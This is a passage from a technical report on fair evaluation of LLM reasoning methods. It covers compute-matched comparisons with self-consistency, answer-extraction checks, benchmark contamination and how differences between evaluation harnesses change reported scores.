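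Demonstrations cost less relative to extra answers when the answers are long. If a reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens per answer, 128 demonstrations cost about as much as three extra answers, even without caching. Prices and caching rules vary, so a report should list new input, cached input and output tokens separately to let readers apply their own prices.

### Elaborate methods at equal budget

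*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared self-consistency with two more elaborate methods under a limit of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. In Reflexion, the model judges its answer, writes down what went wrong and tries again. Self-consistency beat both on every data set except HotpotQA, where it matched them.

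That study used 100 questions per data set and gave no confidence intervals. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, repeated the comparison with 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500 and three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Mirzaei measured how many tokens each method generated, then compared each method with self-consistency at the same token count. To save computation, Mirzaei sampled 16 chains per question once and drew smaller groups from them to simulate votes of every size.

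After a correction for testing several methods at once, no method reliably beat self-consistency in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did reliably worse. The table shows how the choice of baseline affects the conclusion. In best-of-eight, the model picks the best of eight samples, and in Self-Refine it criticises and rewrites its answer three times. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model and test | Method | Accuracy | One greedy chain | Vote at equal cost |
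|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GSM8K | Debate | 86.7 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | Debate | 64.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | Best-of-eight | 90.7 | 88.7 | 93.2 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | Best-of-eight | 71.3 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | Self-Refine | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In the first four rows, the method looks 2 to 5 points better than a single chain of thought and 2 to 3 points worse than a vote that uses the same amount of compute. Only the Self-Refine loss is statistically reliable on its own. Mirzaei's tests could typically detect differences of 5 or 6 points, so the 26 inconclusive comparisons don't rule out small gains or losses.

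Best-of-eight allows a cleaner test, because the evaluator can take a majority vote over the same eight samples. For the two smaller models, majority voting beat the model's own choice by 5 to 17 points. At 7 billion parameters the lead was 1 or 2 points, which could be chance. Mirzaei also cites work in which a model of about that size beat majority voting after it was trained as a verifier, so the result applies to models that check their own answers without such training.

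Mirzaei's budgets counted only output tokens, which favours methods that reread their own text. When Mirzaei also counted input tokens, best-of-eight's deficit on GSM8K with the smallest model grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points.

### Checking what the model actually did

Mirzaei tested the answer-extraction program by giving it the correct answer to every GSM8K and MATH-500 test question in six slightly different layouts, and the program accepted them all. This test catches problems such as a fraction written in an unexpected way, but it misses problems with real outputs that give the answer mid-sentence and continue. An evaluator also needs to read some outputs at each number of demonstrations, k, because k changes how the model writes its answer.

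A hundred outputs marked wrong are a reasonable sample to check. If none of them is actually right, then probably fewer than 3% of all outputs marked wrong are right. For a model that scores 90%, these marking errors would lower the score by at most 0.3 points. Althoubi also reports the share of outputs from which the program could extract an answer, so readers can tell formatting failures from wrong answers.

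Token counts help confirm that a setting took effect. Althoubi reports that Bahuguna tried to switch a hosted model's thinking mode on and off, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it. In Mirzaei's experiment, the smallest model judged all its first answers correct, so Reflexion never retried and became an ordinary chain of thought. In both cases, a reader who saw only the name of the setting would have misunderstood what the model did.

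The report should also state the token limit and the share of answers that reach it. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers close to a limit of 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, and that lower limits reduced accuracy. They also found that scores on AIME 2024 changed by up to 8 points when they ran the same model on different computer clusters, so the methods being compared should run on the same hardware and software.

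### Questions seen in training

Public test questions can end up in training data, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, therefore treats scores on public sets as upper bounds unless the test's creators have taken precautions such as keeping some questions hidden.

Memorised answers can also hide part of a prompt's effect. Suppose a model has memorised 30% of a test and gets those questions right with any prompt. If a new prompt raises accuracy on the other questions by 5 points, the measured gain is only 3.5 points.

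Newer questions offer a partial check. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR and Oat-Zero, two models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, LIMR scored 10.0 points higher than the original model and Oat-Zero 7.3 points higher. On AIME 2025, LIMR scored 0.9 points lower and Oat-Zero only 0.1 points higher. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this difference to overfitting, which could have happened even if the training data didn't contain the 2024 questions, because developers could have chosen the settings that worked best on them. The 2025 problems were also harder for all three models, which may have left less of a gain to measure.

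The safest test questions are those published after the model's training data ends. The evaluator should also remove any test questions, or close copies of them, from the pool of demonstrations.

### What evaluation programs and model reports use

Evaluation harnesses, the programs that build the prompts, run the model and score its answers, differ in how many demonstrations they use for GSM8K. A 2024 version of Confident AI's *GSM8K*, the documentation for its DeepEval harness, gives a default of three demonstrations. EvalScope's *GSM8K* gives four, with chains of thought and a boxed answer. Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* gives ten and has the model put its answer on a last line beginning with "ANSWER:".

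By default, lm-evaluation-harness uses k = 0 and m = 1 and does not check for contaminated questions, according to its *Task Configuration Reference*. The settings for a particular test can override k and m. According to a user's guide on SkillsMP, a less authoritative source, the harness's GSM8K settings use 5 demonstrations in the plain version and 8 in the chain-of-thought version.

Raising m in this program may not change the score. lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* gives an example with 64 answers per question, but by default the program scores only the first. To use all the answers, an evaluator must either average their scores or add a step that takes a vote. The average shows how often a single answer is right, while the vote shows how often the most frequent answer is right. A third measure, often called pass@8, counts a question as solved if any of eight answers is right.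 The Qwen3-1.7B run that averaged 43.8% on AIME 2024 scored 76.7% by that measure.

Evaluation settings vary just as much across model reports. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected the settings that developers of reasoning models used for their published AIME 2024 scores. In these settings, m is the number of answers averaged for each question.

| Model | m | Temperature | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
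| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 64 | 0.6 | 32,768 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 16 | 0.6 | 32,768 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 5 | 0.7 | 32,768 |
| LIMO | 1 | 0 | 32,768 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 1 | 0 | 3,000 |

Developers also seldom rerun the models they compare against under a single set-up. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) found that only 8 of 40 reports on open-weight models did this. Language models analysed the reports, and a script checked the quotations they cited as evidence. *Rufus-Air* (2026), one such model report, describes its table as a comparison with published results, not one made under common conditions. On one test of customer-service agents, changing the model that played the customer changed a score by up to 23.7 points.

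Differences between harnesses can be larger than most gains from prompting. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for the same LLaMA model, which differed because of the harness. In *Is the gsm8k evaluated few-shot (no CoT)?*, a Hugging Face user, imone, pointed out that Llama 2 70B scored 56.8% on GSM8K in its developers' paper but 33.9% on a public leaderboard, and asked whether the leaderboard had left out the chains of thought. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) found that the top-ranked model on multiple-choice tests varied across 24 combinations of settings.

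Adding a fixed number of points afterwards cannot correct for such differences, because eight demonstrations help some models and hurt others, and the effect also depends on the test and the scoring rule. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes flagging any two scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5% of the scale. This threshold is useful on GSM8K, where 5 points is far more than chance would produce, but on a single pass over AIME it would often flag ordinary noise.

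To compare two methods from different papers, a reader has to rerun both under the same settings or obtain each method's answers to every question. Batzner and colleagues' public database has an optional file for the prompt, output and score of every question. With those records, others can rescore answers that the scoring software parsed incorrectly and, if the prompts and settings match, run a paired test without rerunning the models.
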